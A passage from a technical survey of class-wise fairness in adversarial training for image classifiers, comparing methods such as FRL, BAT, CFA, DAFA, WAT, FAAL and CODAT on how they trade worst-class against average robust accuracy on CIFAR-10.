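Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) argue in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* that resemblance between classes, which all of these experiments treat as a handicap, can also help. Wheels do not distinguish a car from a truck, but a network that ignored them for that reason would lose useful evidence for distinguishing both from the other eight classes, such as cats, frogs and ships.

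They measured how much a network relies on such shared features. The score for class i is a sum of features, each multiplied by a weight, so one can list how much each feature contributes. Averaging these lists over the attacked test images of class i gives a vector A_i. The similarity between two classes is the cosine of the angle between their vectors,

$$C_{ij}=\frac{A_i\cdot A_j}{\lVert A_i\rVert\,\lVert A_j\rVert}$$

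and the total for the network is the sum of all positive C_ij with i ≠ j. With ten classes, the total cannot exceed 90. The table gives it for 18-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy in brackets. The accuracies are best compared within a column, since the test radius may vary with the training radius.

| Stage of training | Radius 8/255 | Radius 12/255 | Radius 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
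| Epoch 10 | 16.7 (36.9%) | 15.6 (29.8%) | 14.4 (23.8%) |
| Most robust epoch | 25.6 (47.8%) | 18.9 (38.7%) | 17.5 (31.3%) |
| End of training | 9.0 (42.5%) | 8.7 (34.1%) | 8.4 (28.1%) |

At every radius, reliance on shared features rises until the network is at its most robust and then falls by half or more. Wei and colleagues found a similar fall on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with ℓ2 attacks, and in a vision transformer. They propose that the fall is a cause of overfitting. Wheels in a photograph of a car raise the scores for both "car" and "truck", and the training loss penalizes the higher "truck" score. Late in training, when little loss remains, the network can reduce it further if it stops using wheels and memorizes details that only cars have.

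A small model with three classes illustrates both the benefit and the penalty. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one feature with each of the other two. All the features that a class has follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let w be the weight on a class's own feature and v the weight on each shared one. For an image of class 1 attacked towards class 2, the feature that classes 1 and 2 share cancels out, but the one that classes 1 and 3 share still counts in favour of class 1. Working through the model, the chance that class 1 keeps the higher score at radius ε is

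$$\Phi\left(\frac{w+v}{\sqrt{w^2+v^2}}\cdot\frac{\mu-2\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

The first fraction is 1 if the network gives shared features no weight and √2 if it gives them equal weight. When (μ − 2ε)/σ = 1, giving them equal weight raises the chance from 84% to 92%, because the network then uses two independent pieces of evidence instead of one.

Training may drop the shared features all the same. The loss in this model depends only on the strongest wrong class, which is the one against which the shared evidence happens to be weaker. That weaker value averages μ − σ/√π, so training keeps the shared features only while

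$$\varepsilon<\tfrac12\Big(\mu-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\Big)$$

Training keeps the class's own feature up to the higher limit of μ/2. Between the two limits, it discards features that would have improved robustness.

The evidence from real networks is a correlation across training. Memorization, the size of the weights and the difficulty of the attacked images all change at the same time. The measure is also computed from attacked images, so a fall in robustness could lower it. Wei and colleagues also show photographs that the network classified correctly at its best epoch but incorrectly at the end of training. In one, a photograph of a car, the network's attention had shrunk from the whole vehicle to the roof. These examples make the mechanism plausible but cannot show how common it is.

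This is consistent with *DAFA*, which compares classes within one network and finds that those closest to others tend to have low robustness. Wei and colleagues compare networks at different stages of training and find that more feature sharing between classes is associated with higher average robustness. A feature shared by cats and dogs can make both harder to misclassify as trucks while leaving each vulnerable to being misclassified as the other.

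Wei and colleagues report no robust accuracy for individual classes, so it is unknown whether cats lose more of it than other classes when a network drops shared features. They could, since cats resemble several other classes and may rely on shared features more than most. But many attacks on cats make the network mistake them for those same classes, and a feature that only cats and dogs share doesn't help the network tell them apart.

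## Trials of class-specific weights and attack strengths

Ordinary adversarial training gives every image equal weight in the loss and uses the same radius for every attack. The most direct remedies for a weak class either give its images more weight or change the strength of the attacks on them. Researchers have tried both since 2020, and they disagree about whether to train a weak class with stronger or weaker attacks.

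### Weights that follow accuracy

Benz and colleagues first tried to use the confusion matrix as a penalty in the loss, but it either lowered overall accuracy considerably or hardly changed the imbalance. They then gave each class c a weight γ_c, which multiplies the loss on its images. All weights start at 1. After each epoch, the training procedure compares the accuracy of the class, τ_c, with the overall accuracy, ζ:

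$$\gamma_c \leftarrow \begin{cases}\gamma_c+0.05 & \text{if } \tau_c\le\zeta\\ \gamma_c-0.05 & \text{if } \tau_c>\zeta\end{cases}$$

The step is the same size however far a class is from the average, so a class one point below average gains weight as fast as a class thirty points below. The formula also sets no lower limit on the weights, so a class that stays above average for 20 epochs would end up with a weight of zero.

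The table shows the results for a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. The shortfall is how far the worst class falls below the average, in percentage points.

| Training and test images | Average accuracy, equal weights (%) | Average accuracy, adaptive weights (%) | Shortfall, equal weights | Shortfall, adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural training, unaltered images | 92.9 | 91.1 | about 9 | under 3 |
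| Adversarial training, unaltered images | 78.9 | 75 | about 30 | about 10 |
| Adversarial training, attacked images | 48.8 | 40.2 | over 30 | about 15 |

Robust accuracy on cats rose by about 7 points, which accounts for less than half of the reduction in the shortfall. The rest came from an 8.6-point fall in the average. Across ten classes, that fall is a net loss of 86 points, so the other nine classes lost about 93 points between them, or roughly 13 for each point that cats gained.

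### Favouring one chosen class

The same weights can protect a class that matters more than the others, such as pedestrians. Benz and colleagues tested this by giving the cat class fixed weights and every other class a weight of 1. They used natural training and unaltered images, so the test measures accuracy, not robustness. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Weight on cats | Accuracy on cats (%) | Average accuracy (%) | Average of the other nine classes (%) |
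|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7 | 92.9 | 93.9 |
| 10 | 84.1 | 90.8 | 91.5 |
| 20 | 84.6 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| 50 | 93.1 | 80.2 | 78.8 |
| 100 | 97.0 | 60.9 | 56.9 |

A weight of 20 raised accuracy on cats by less than a point, which is within the sampling error, and lowered average accuracy by almost 4 points. One likely reason for the small gain is that a naturally trained network fits nearly all of its training images, so their loss is close to zero and multiplying it changes little. Much larger weights did raise accuracy on cats, but they sharply lowered average accuracy.

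At a weight of 100, the network misclassified about 3,900 of the 9,000 test images that do not show cats. Benz and colleagues do not report which labels it gave them. If it labelled only half of those misclassified images as cats, two thirds of its "cat" labels would be wrong. A driving system that over-predicted pedestrians in the same way could often brake when no pedestrian was there.

### Fair Robust Learning

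Xu and colleagues designed a more elaborate method, Fair Robust Learning (FRL), around their definition of robust fairness, which limits how far the error of any class may exceed the average. They replaced the limit on robust error with one on boundary error, because robust error includes standard error and a weight on it would affect both. The training problem is then to minimize R_std + R_bndy while satisfying, for every class i,

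$$R_{\text{std}}(i)-R_{\text{std}}\le\tau_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{bndy}}(i)-R_{\text{bndy}}\le\tau_2$$

A standard way to handle such constraints is to attach a price, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each violation. FRL has two multipliers for each class, φ for standard error and ψ for boundary error. With (·)⁺ meaning that negative values count as zero, the objective becomes

$$R_{\text{std}}+R_{\text{bndy}}+\sum_i \varphi_i\,\big(R_{\text{std}}(i)-R_{\text{std}}-\tau_1\big)^+ +\sum_i \psi_i\,\big(R_{\text{bndy}}(i)-R_{\text{bndy}}-\tau_2\big)^+$$

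The network's weights should make this quantity small, while the multipliers should make it large. The algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Start from an adversarially trained network and set every multiplier to zero.
2. Measure the standard and boundary error of each class on held-out images.
3. Change each multiplier in proportion to the violation. For standard error, add α(R_std(i) − R_std − τ₁) to φ_i. This amount is negative if the class meets its constraint.
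4. Train the network with the new multipliers, so that classes in violation count for more.
5. Return to step 2 until every class meets both constraints.

Xu and colleagues set both tolerances to 5 or 7 percentage points and α to 0.05, and they held out 300 training images per class for the measurements. With so few images, a boundary error near 50% has a standard error of 2.9 points, more than half of the smaller tolerance, so some adjustments will be caused by noise.

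This version, called Reweight, changes only weights. Another version, Remargin, handles boundary error by changing the attack radius of each class:

$$\varepsilon_i \leftarrow \varepsilon_i\,\exp\!\big(\alpha^{*}(R_{\text{bndy}}(i)-\tau_2)\big)$$

No radius may exceed 16/255, because large radii lower standard accuracy. The published formula subtracts the tolerance but not the average boundary error. Taken literally, it would enlarge the radii of all ten classes, because each has a boundary error above 5%, and the radii of the weakest classes would grow fastest. Xu and colleagues write that Remargin increases the radius for some classes, so the formula may be missing a term.

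The table gives their error rates in percent for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 under PGD, with tolerances of 5 points. The "worst" columns may refer to different classes.

| Method | Standard, average | Standard, worst | Boundary, average | Boundary, worst | Robust, average | Robust, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 15.5 | 33.8 | 40.9 | 55.9 | 56.4 | 82.7 |
| TRADES, heavy penalty | 19.6 | 39.1 | 29.9 | 49.5 | 49.3 | 77.6 |
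| FRL, Reweight | 16.0 | 22.5 | 41.6 | 54.2 | 57.6 | 73.3 |
| FRL, Remargin | 16.9 | 24.9 | 35.0 | 50.6 | 51.9 | 75.5 |
| FRL, both | 17.0 | 26.8 | 35.7 | 44.5 | 52.7 | 69.5 |

Compared with PGD training, the combined method lowered the worst-class robust error by 13.2 points and the average robust error by 3.7. Its constraints allowed each class's standard and boundary errors to be at most 5 points above average, but on the test images the worst standard error was 9.8 points above average and the worst boundary error was 8.8 points above.

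TRADES, from which FRL borrows its boundary term, is a more demanding baseline than PGD training. Against TRADES with a heavy penalty, the combined method was 8.1 points better on the worst class but 3.4 points worse on average. In a wider network, it was 4.7 points better on the worst class but 5.9 points worse on average. On SVHN, by contrast, the 18-layer version improved on PGD training in both measures, lowering the average robust error from 46.4% to 43.9% and the worst-class robust error from 73.7% to 64.0%.

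Later groups obtained smaller gains on CIFAR-10. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022) reran the combined method in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*. Its worst-class robust error was 80.6% with a tolerance of 5 points and 76.2% with a tolerance of 7, compared with 81.2% for PGD training. The looser constraint gave the better result, which suggests that FRL is sensitive to details of training.

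### Why weight alone did not protect deer

To find out why Reweight hardly reduced the worst boundary error, Xu and colleagues varied the training settings for one class at a time. In one set of networks, they multiplied the weight on that class's boundary error by up to 4.5. In another, they multiplied its training radius by up to 2.5 and left the weights unchanged. They published the results for deer, the class with the highest boundary error under PGD training.

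Giving the deer class more weight lowered its boundary error but raised its standard error, so its robust error improved little. A larger attack radius lowered both its boundary error and its robust error without raising its standard error.

The weight may have failed because boundary error excludes images that the network misclassifies even before the attack. For example, a network that labels a deer as a horse both before and after the attack has no boundary error on that image. Putting more and more weight on boundary error during training rewards the network for keeping the same answer under attack, even when that answer is wrong.

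Weights can still improve robustness. Reweight lowered the worst-class robust error from 82.7% to 73.3%, most of the improvement that the combined method achieved. But it did so mainly by reducing standard error, which fell by 11.3 points in the worst class, while the worst boundary error fell by only 1.7 points.

The deer experiment also has gaps. Its radius was 2.5 times the usual one, or 20/255, which is above the cap that FRL itself imposes. The results cover only the treated class, so they do not show whether horses, birds or cats lost robustness in exchange.

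### A smaller penalty on dogs

Tian and colleagues made such an exchange deliberately. They modified TRADES to give each class its own weight, β_c, on the penalty for differences between clean and attacked predictions. Attacks had made the model misclassify many cats as dogs, so they lowered the weight for dogs from 6 to 0.5 and kept it at 6 for the other nine classes, including cats.

Under the temperature-scaled PGD attack, robust accuracy on cats rose from 26.2% to 33.6%, while robust accuracy on dogs fell from 43.0% to 34.1%. When the penalty for misclassifying attacked dogs is small, training does little to keep them classified as dogs, so the boundary between the two classes can move away from the cats. The loss on dogs exceeded the gain on cats by 1.5 points, but worst-class accuracy improved because dogs started high enough to remain above cats after the drop.

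Tian and colleagues also combined this training with white backgrounds behind the cat test images. Robust accuracy on cats reached 43.5%, only 3.2 points more than with white backgrounds alone. The benefits of the two changes seem to overlap, since each reduces the number of cat images that an attack can make the network classify as dogs.

The method requires choosing the class pair and penalty size by hand. This is easy for cats and dogs but would be laborious for a dataset with 100 classes, where many classes have several close neighbours.

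### Stopping the attack at the boundary

Sun and colleagues' method, Balance Adversarial Training (BAT), adjusts the attack for each image to address two imbalances they saw in PGD training. An attack needs fewer steps to change the predicted label of a cat image than of a car image, and the wrong labels are disproportionately from a few classes, which tend to be the weak ones.

For each training image, BAT runs PGD for at most ten steps and stops as soon as the network's answer is wrong. It keeps two versions of the image: x⁻, the last one that the network still classified correctly, and x⁺, the first one that it misclassified. The loss for an image of class y has three parts:

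$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x^-),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),f(x^+)\big)+\alpha\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(U,f(x^-)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(U,f(x^+)\big)\Big]$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, and KL measures the difference between two probability distributions. U gives every class the same probability, so the bracketed term pushes the network towards equal class probabilities near the boundary. This is meant to keep attacks from favouring particular wrong classes. BAT stops attacking an image early if the network is easily fooled on it, so in effect it trains weak classes against weaker attacks.

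Under PGD, Sun and colleagues measured an average robust error of 44.5% and a worst-class error of 70.3%, both lower than those of every baseline they ran. The worst-class error was 73.9% without the bracket, and 77.7% when they kept the bracket but used unaltered images and full ten-step attacks in place of x⁻ and x⁺.

The ranking reversed when *DAFA* retrained BAT with the original code and tested it with Adaptive Auto Attack, an automated attack stronger than PGD. The table compares the two sets of results, with Sun and colleagues' error rates converted to accuracies.

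| Method | PGD, average (%) | PGD, worst class (%) | Adaptive Auto Attack, average (%) | Adaptive Auto Attack, worst class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 52.6 | 26.2 | 49.8 | 21.3 |
| BAT | 55.5 | 29.7 | 45.9 | 17.8 |

The columns come from separately trained networks, but the two BAT networks seem comparable, since both classified about 87% of unaltered images correctly. BAT's average accuracy was 9.6 points lower on the stronger test than on the PGD test, a drop more than three times as large as that of TRADES. On the stronger test, BAT's accuracy on its worst class was also lower than that of plain TRADES.

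The pull towards flat predictions is a likely reason, since such predictions had already made MART and hypersphere embedding look more robust under PGD than they were. Weaker training attacks could also have reduced BAT's real robustness while raising its standard accuracy. Sun and colleagues also ran AutoAttack but based their main comparison on PGD.

### Smaller radii for weak classes

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CFA*, also weaken the attacks on weak classes, but with an explicit radius for each class. If t_c is the robust accuracy of class c on the training images and λ a constant, the radius for the next epoch is

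$$\varepsilon_c=(\lambda+t_c)\,\varepsilon$$

With λ = 0.5 and the usual radius of 8/255, a class with 25% robust accuracy would get a radius of 6/255, and a class with 80% would get 10.4/255. When CFA builds on TRADES, a similar rule gives weak classes a smaller penalty weight β_c.

CFA also averages the network's weights across training checkpoints, which often improves robustness. It leaves out any checkpoint whose weakest class falls below a set accuracy on held-out images, because the robustness of individual classes fluctuates from epoch to epoch even when average robustness is steady.

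In *DAFA*'s tests, adding CFA to TRADES raised worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 21.3% to 27.6% and average robust accuracy from 49.8% to 50.8%. CFA was the only method described here that improved both under the stronger attack. Average standard accuracy fell by about 2 points, while worst-class standard accuracy barely changed. On STL-10 and CIFAR-100, CFA had little effect on worst-class accuracy.

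The radius rule, the penalty rule, the averaging and the choice of checkpoints all changed at once, so these results do not show that smaller radii helped the weak class.

### Weights that follow resemblance

The weighting methods of Benz and colleagues and Xu and colleagues treat each class according to its errors alone. *DAFA* also considers which other classes each class resembles. It reports that attacked cat images are mostly misclassified as other animals, and argues that restraining the car and ship classes does little to help the cat class.

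An experiment by Sun and colleagues supports this argument. They removed four of the strong classes (cars, frogs, ships and trucks) from CIFAR-10 and retrained a network. The worst-class robust error hardly changed, falling from 81.2% to 80.5%.

*DAFA* first trains a network in the ordinary way for 70 epochs. It then calculates p_i(j), the average probability that the network gives to class j when the attacked image belongs to class i. For every pair of classes, it moves some weight from the easier class to the harder one. If i is the harder class, the amount is

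$$\lambda\,p_i(j)\,p_j(j)$$

The factor p_i(j) is large if i resembles j, and p_j(j) is large if j is easy. Every class starts with a weight of 1, and the transfers don't change the total.

Tian and colleagues' confusion row for cats, from their TRADES network, gives a rough idea of the sizes if we use the share of attacked cats given each label as the average probability. With λ = 1, dogs would add 0.109 to the weight for cats, while cars would add only 0.013. The final weight for cats would be 1.36, with the other five animals contributing about 81% of the increase.

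The weight W_i multiplies both the cross-entropy loss on unaltered images of the class and the attack radius, so a weight of 1.36 gives a radius of 10.9/255. *DAFA* does not change the TRADES penalty weight. Wei and colleagues had found that a large penalty on the worst class can lower average standard accuracy without making that class more robust, and the *DAFA* experiments had the same result.

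*DAFA* tested the two changes separately on CIFAR-10, using Adaptive Auto Attack.

| Training | Average robust accuracy (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 49.8 | 21.3 |
| Class-specific loss weight only | 49.4 | 28.1 |
| Class-specific radius only | 49.5 | 23.6 |
| Both | 49.1 | 30.5 |

In *DAFA*'s test, the loss weight alone gained 6.8 points on the worst class, the radius alone gained 2.3, and the two together gained 9.2. This seems to contradict the deer experiment, in which the radius helped and the weight did not. But Xu and colleagues had put the weight on boundary error, whereas *DAFA* puts it on the classification loss for unaltered images, which a network cannot reduce by being consistently wrong. *DAFA* also changes the radii only modestly, so its test provides little evidence about radii of twice the usual size.

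The improvement was smaller on datasets where worst-class robust accuracy was already close to zero. On STL-10, it rose from 7.7% to 10.7%, while the average fell from 31.4% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-100, worst-class robust accuracy rose by one image in a hundred, from 1.3% to 2.3%.

### Attacks aimed at one class

All of these methods train on untargeted attacks, which are designed to cause any misclassification, whereas a targeted attack is designed to produce one particular label. Benz and colleagues had planned to aim targeted attacks at the vulnerable class during training, on the intuition that this might make that class more robust, but they reported no results.

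Which class adversarial training protects depends on the direction of the attack. If an attack pushes a dog image towards "cat", the image keeps its "dog" label during training, so the network learns to classify somewhat cat-like images as dogs. This protects dog images but may make cat images more vulnerable. Protecting cat images would require attacks that push them towards "dog".

In 2024, Medi, Jung and Keuper proposed FAIR-TAT, which replaces the untargeted attacks in adversarial training with targeted ones, and they reported a better compromise between accuracy and fairness. Choosing the target gives finer control than a class weight because it determines which boundary the training acts on. A larger attack radius for cats, by contrast, affects their boundaries with every other class the attack can reach.

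### Why a larger radius can hurt or help

Ma and colleagues found that robust accuracy on cats fell when they trained all classes at larger radii. Xu and colleagues found that deer became more robust when only deer had a larger radius. The two results are compatible because the position of the boundary between two classes depends on the radii of both.

The two-class Gaussian model shows this exactly. Suppose that the hard class has training radius ε_h and the easy class ε_e. Training then acts as if each class's centre had moved towards the other class by its own radius. If t(η) is the best natural threshold for centres at distance η from zero in each of d coordinates, the new threshold works out to

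$$t\Big(\eta-\frac{\varepsilon_h+\varepsilon_e}{2}\Big)-\frac d2\,(\varepsilon_h-\varepsilon_e)$$

The first term depends only on the average radius. As that average grows, the threshold moves towards the hard class, just as it does when the attack on every class gets stronger. The second term depends on the difference between the radii and moves the threshold away from the class with the larger radius.

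The table applies the formula to the earlier two-dimensional example, with variances of 2 and 1. The test radius is 0.5 in every row.

| Radius, hard class | Radius, easy class | Robust error, hard class (%) | Robust error, easy class (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.68 | 3.06 | 3.87 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.04 | 2.03 | 4.03 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.09 | 5.47 | 4.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 8.57 | 1.05 | 4.81 |

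Doubling both classes' radii raises the hard class's error by 1.4 points. Doubling only the hard class's radius lowers its error by 1.6 points but raises the easy class's error by 2.4. No choice of radii improves the average, because training at the test radius already gives the lowest average error that a linear classifier can reach here.

In this model, leaving both radii at 0.5 and weighting errors on the hard class about 2.2 times as heavily puts the threshold in the same place as doubling that class's radius. Changing the weight and changing the radius are interchangeable when a classifier can only move one threshold. In a deep network they can have different effects, as with deer, because the network can also change which features it uses.

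*DAFA* tested unequal radii in real networks by training classifiers to separate birds from cats. Each classifier was trained with a different pair of radii, one for each class, but all faced the same attack in the test. The classifiers performed similarly on the two classes when the training radii were equal, but otherwise had higher accuracy on the class with the larger radius, with or without an attack.

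The last row of the table corresponds to the radius rule in CFA, which gives the easy class the larger radius. In the model, this rule makes the hard class much weaker. CFA's improvement on the worst class must therefore come from its other components or from something the model leaves out. Overfitting is one candidate, since it may be difficult to fit images of a hard class at a large radius without memorizing them.

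### Transfers between classes and overall gains

A method can raise worst-class accuracy by lowering accuracy on other classes or by making the network more robust in general. Comparing the changes in average and worst-class accuracy roughly separates these two effects. The table uses the CIFAR-10 results in *DAFA*, which tested all four methods with the same attack. The last column assumes that the same class was the weakest in every network.

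| Method added to TRADES | Change in average robust accuracy (points) | Change in worst class (points) | Total change in the other nine classes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRL | −5.1 | +4.5 | −56 |
| BAT | −3.9 | −3.5 | −36 |
| CFA | +1.0 | +6.3 | +4 |
| DAFA | −0.8 | +9.2 | −17 |

With FRL, the other classes lost about 12 points for each point that the worst class gained, a ratio similar to that in the experiment by Benz and colleagues. With DAFA, they lost less than 2. DAFA's gain still comes mainly at the other classes' expense, but their loss is much smaller because DAFA moves boundaries that many attacked images cross.

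Moving the boundary between two neighbouring classes can transfer accuracy from one to the other with little loss in average accuracy. At the boundary that minimizes average error, the two classes are equally dense, so a small shift gains about as many correctly classified images in one class as it loses in the other. Larger shifts lose more than they gain. Moving a weak class's boundary with a distant class is less useful, because few images lie near it. If that boundary is already two standard deviations from the centre of a normally distributed weak class, only 2.3% of the class lies beyond it, and no shift could gain more than that.

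CFA is the only method in the table with an overall gain, but its weight averaging may explain this gain. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, weight averaging without class-specific settings provided much of the improvement in average robustness. With weight averaging added, DAFA's average robust accuracy was comparable to CFA's, and its worst-class accuracy was considerably higher.

The average gain that Xu and colleagues reported for FRL may have a similar explanation. In the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, every version that enlarged the radii had a lower average robust error than the 56.4% of PGD training. Reweight alone was less consistent, with an error of 57.6% at a tolerance of 5 points and 54.0% at a tolerance of 7. TRADES with a heavy penalty had a larger average gain without treating any class differently. The overall gains in these trials seem to come mostly from stronger or more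 stable training, while the class-specific settings mostly affect how robustness is distributed among the classes.

It is still unclear how best to choose these settings. Zhi and colleagues object that most of these methods choose class weights by heuristics or intuition, with no guarantee that the weights are optimal.

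## Trials of worst-class objectives, soft labels and added data

Several methods since 2023 use a worst-case calculation to set class weights, rather than intuition, which may be a poor guide. Others keep the weights unchanged and modify the labels or the training images.

### An opponent that sets the class weights

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model for the worst mixture of data within a stated set of mixtures. To apply it to classes, write R_c(θ) for the average loss of class c under attack and q_c for the weight of that class. The training problem is

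$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q\in Q}\;\sum_{c} q_c\,R_c(\theta)$$

Training minimizes the largest weighted average of the class losses, where the weights add up to 1 and come from an allowed set Q. If Q contains only equal weights, this is ordinary adversarial training. If Q contains every possible set of weights, training minimizes the loss of the worst class alone. For any Q, the maximum is an upper limit on the average loss for every mixture of classes in Q.

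An unrestricted opponent causes problems in practice because training would work on one class until another became worse, then switch. When Zhang and colleagues proposed FAAL (Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning) in 2024, they cited earlier work in which unrestricted DRO was too pessimistic and often did no better than ordinary training. WAT (worst-class adversarial training), FAAL and CODAT (Class Optimal Distribution Adversarial Training) each restrict the opponent in a different way.

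To illustrate the difference, suppose the losses under attack stay at 1.8 for cats, 1.2 for dogs and 0.6 for cars. The table uses settings from the papers' CIFAR-10 experiments.

| Rule | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Opponent without limits | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WAT, after 1 epoch | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| WAT, after 10 epochs | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
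| WAT, after 50 epochs | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| FAAL | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| CODAT | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

In real training, changing the class weights changes the losses. When cats get more weight, their loss falls, the loss of some other class may rise, and the weights change again.

### WAT: weights with a memory

Li and Liu took WAT's update from the Hedge algorithm, a method for repeated games. After each epoch, WAT measures the TRADES loss of every class on held-out validation images. The weight of class k in epoch t is proportional to

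$$\exp\Big(\eta\sum_{i<t}L_k^{(i)}\Big)$$

where L_k^(i) is the validation loss of the class in epoch i. The average over all classes also takes part as if it were one more class, so some of the weight always stays spread evenly. The table uses η = 0.1 and includes this share.

Because the losses accumulate, WAT puts no fixed limit on the weights, and a class that stays worst for long enough ends up with nearly all the weight. Earlier losses also keep affecting the weights. If the cat loss in the example fell to the dog loss after ten epochs, cats would still have more weight than dogs until their loss had been lower than the dog loss for a while.

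Li and Liu prove a guarantee for losses between 0 and 1. With K classes and T epochs,

$$\max_k\min_t L_k^{(t)}\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t}\sum_k w_k^{(t)}L_k^{(t)}+\frac{\ln(K+1)}{T\eta}$$

With ten classes, 100 epochs and η = 0.1, the last term is 0.24, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. The order of "max" and "min" on the left is a bigger weakness, because it lets each class use its own best epoch. If cats do best at epoch 40 and deer at epoch 80, the theorem covers each class at its own epoch, but a user has to pick one network. Li and Liu describe the result as a bound for the best classifier, which is more than it proves.

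They also showed why choosing a class weight by hand is hard. They trained networks with TRADES and varied the weight of the weakest class, apparently cats, while the other nine classes shared the rest equally. Raising the weight from 0.05 to 0.15 improved worst-class robustness by 23.1% and hardly changed the average, but raising it to 0.25 lowered both. The starting weight was half an equal share, which would be 0.1, so part of the first improvement came only from correcting that low weight.

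### FAAL: a new calculation for every batch

FAAL has no memory and needs no validation images. For each batch it attacks the images, measures how badly each class is doing, and solves for the worst weights within a fixed distance of equal ones. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\frac1C\sum_{c}\ln\frac{1}{C\,w_c}\;\le\;\tau$$

where C is the number of classes and w_c the weight of class c. The left side is zero for equal weights and grows without limit as any weight approaches zero, so FAAL never abandons a class entirely. With ten classes and the usual τ = 0.5, no class can receive more than about 57% of the weight.

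The weights depend on a margin, not on the training loss. The margin is the highest probability that the network gives to a wrong class minus the probability of the correct one, averaged over the class. It always lies between −1 and 1, so a few images with enormous cross-entropy cannot dominate the calculation. (The table above uses the same three losses for every method to keep them comparable.)

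Zhang and colleagues state that the FAAL loss exceeds the loss on new data, even if the class mixture has shifted, with probability at least

$$1-e^{-\tau n+O(n)}$$

for n observations. As printed, this guarantees nothing, because a term of order n in the exponent can cancel −τn. They presumably mean a term that grows more slowly than n. Even then, the theorem concerns a change in how common the classes are, and CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of every class in both training and test images. It does not show that the weakest class becomes robust.

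### CODAT: weights from a formula

Zhi and colleagues measure the distance from equal weights by the χ² divergence instead. With R̄ for the mean class loss, V for the variance of the class losses and ρ for the limit on the distance (the paper writes η), the opponent's best weights are

$$q_c=\frac1C\left[1+\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{V}}\,\big(R_c-\bar R\big)\right]$$

Substituting them into the training problem removes the opponent altogether. What remains is an ordinary loss,

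$$\bar R+\sqrt{\rho V}$$

In the example, V is 0.24. Zhi and colleagues chose ρ = 0.3 for an 18-layer network. With that value, the loss is 1.2 + 0.27 = 1.47, the same as the loss calculated from the weights in the table. On ten classes, this ρ limits any single class to 26% of the weight, less than half of FAAL's maximum.

The formula can give a class a negative weight, which the stated problem does not allow, so in those cases it no longer solves that problem. This happens when the class's loss is more than 1/√ρ standard deviations below the mean. That threshold is 1.83 at ρ = 0.3 but only 1.12 at ρ = 0.8, the value used for a wide network. In the three-class example, ρ = 0.8 gives cars a weight of −0.03, so training would push the network to do slightly worse on cars. The strongest class on CIFAR-10 could easily be that far below the mean.

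Zhi and colleagues trained networks with the limit ρ set between 0.1 and 2.0. As ρ increased, average robustness fell throughout, while worst-class robustness rose and then fell. They attribute the later decline to giving the opponent too much freedom, which makes the model overly conservative. Negative weights might also help explain this decline.

CODAT and FAAL both depend on class averages within a batch. CODAT uses batches of 128 images, which contain about 13 images of each CIFAR-10 class, so the averages are noisy. On CIFAR-100, a typical batch of that size would be missing about 28 of the 100 classes. WAT avoids this problem by measuring each class on many held-out images, but it can update the class weights only once an epoch.

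### Penalties on unequal losses and on confusion

CODAT's loss closely resembles the earlier remedy of Ma and colleagues, called FAT, which adds the variance V itself where CODAT adds its square root. If λ is the strength of their penalty, the effective weight of class c during training is

$$\frac1C\big[1+2\lambda\,(R_c-\bar R)\big]$$

FAT therefore reweights the classes less as they become more equal, but CODAT does not. With λ = 0.56, FAT gives cats a weight of 0.56, the same as CODAT does in the example. If all the gaps between the classes halved, FAT would lower that weight to 0.45, but CODAT would leave it at 0.56. CODAT would keep the same weight even for losses of 1.21, 1.20 and 1.19, where the ranking within a batch could be pure chance. FAT has the opposite weakness, because it may stop reweighting while a gap remains. In Ma and colleagues' own trial, FAT reduced the variance moderately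 without lowering average robustness.

Jin and colleagues' penalty also takes into account which wrong class the model chooses. They add the spectral norm of the robust confusion matrix to the loss, a choice motivated by their bound on worst-class error. Suppose an attack makes a network label 40% of cats as dogs and 25% of dogs as cats, while every other confusion is at 5%. With rows for the predicted class and columns for the true one, in the order cat, dog, car, the matrix is

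$$\mathcal C=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.25&0.05\\0.40&0&0.05\\0.05&0.05&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has a spectral norm of 0.406, and the penalty acts most strongly on the entries that change this norm most. A small reduction in cats labelled as dogs lowers the norm by 0.98 times as much. The factor is 0.13 for cats labelled as cars and less than 0.01 for dogs labelled as cats. Training can therefore move the boundary between cats and dogs in favour of cats, and the extra dogs labelled as cats will add almost nothing to the penalty until the two errors are about equally common. A class weight on cats would instead count the few cats mistaken for cars as heavily as those mistaken for dogs.

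The matrix is hard to penalize directly because it counts wrong answers, and counts do not change smoothly with the network's weights. Training needs a smooth substitute, such as predicted probabilities, and how well the penalty works depends on how closely the substitute tracks those counts.

### Sharper labels for weak classes

Zhao and colleagues don't change the image weights, which set how much each image counts, or the attack. They replace the usual labels with soft ones, which give some of the probability to incorrect classes. This changes how confident the network is trained to become, because the loss on an image is lowest when the network's predictions match the label.

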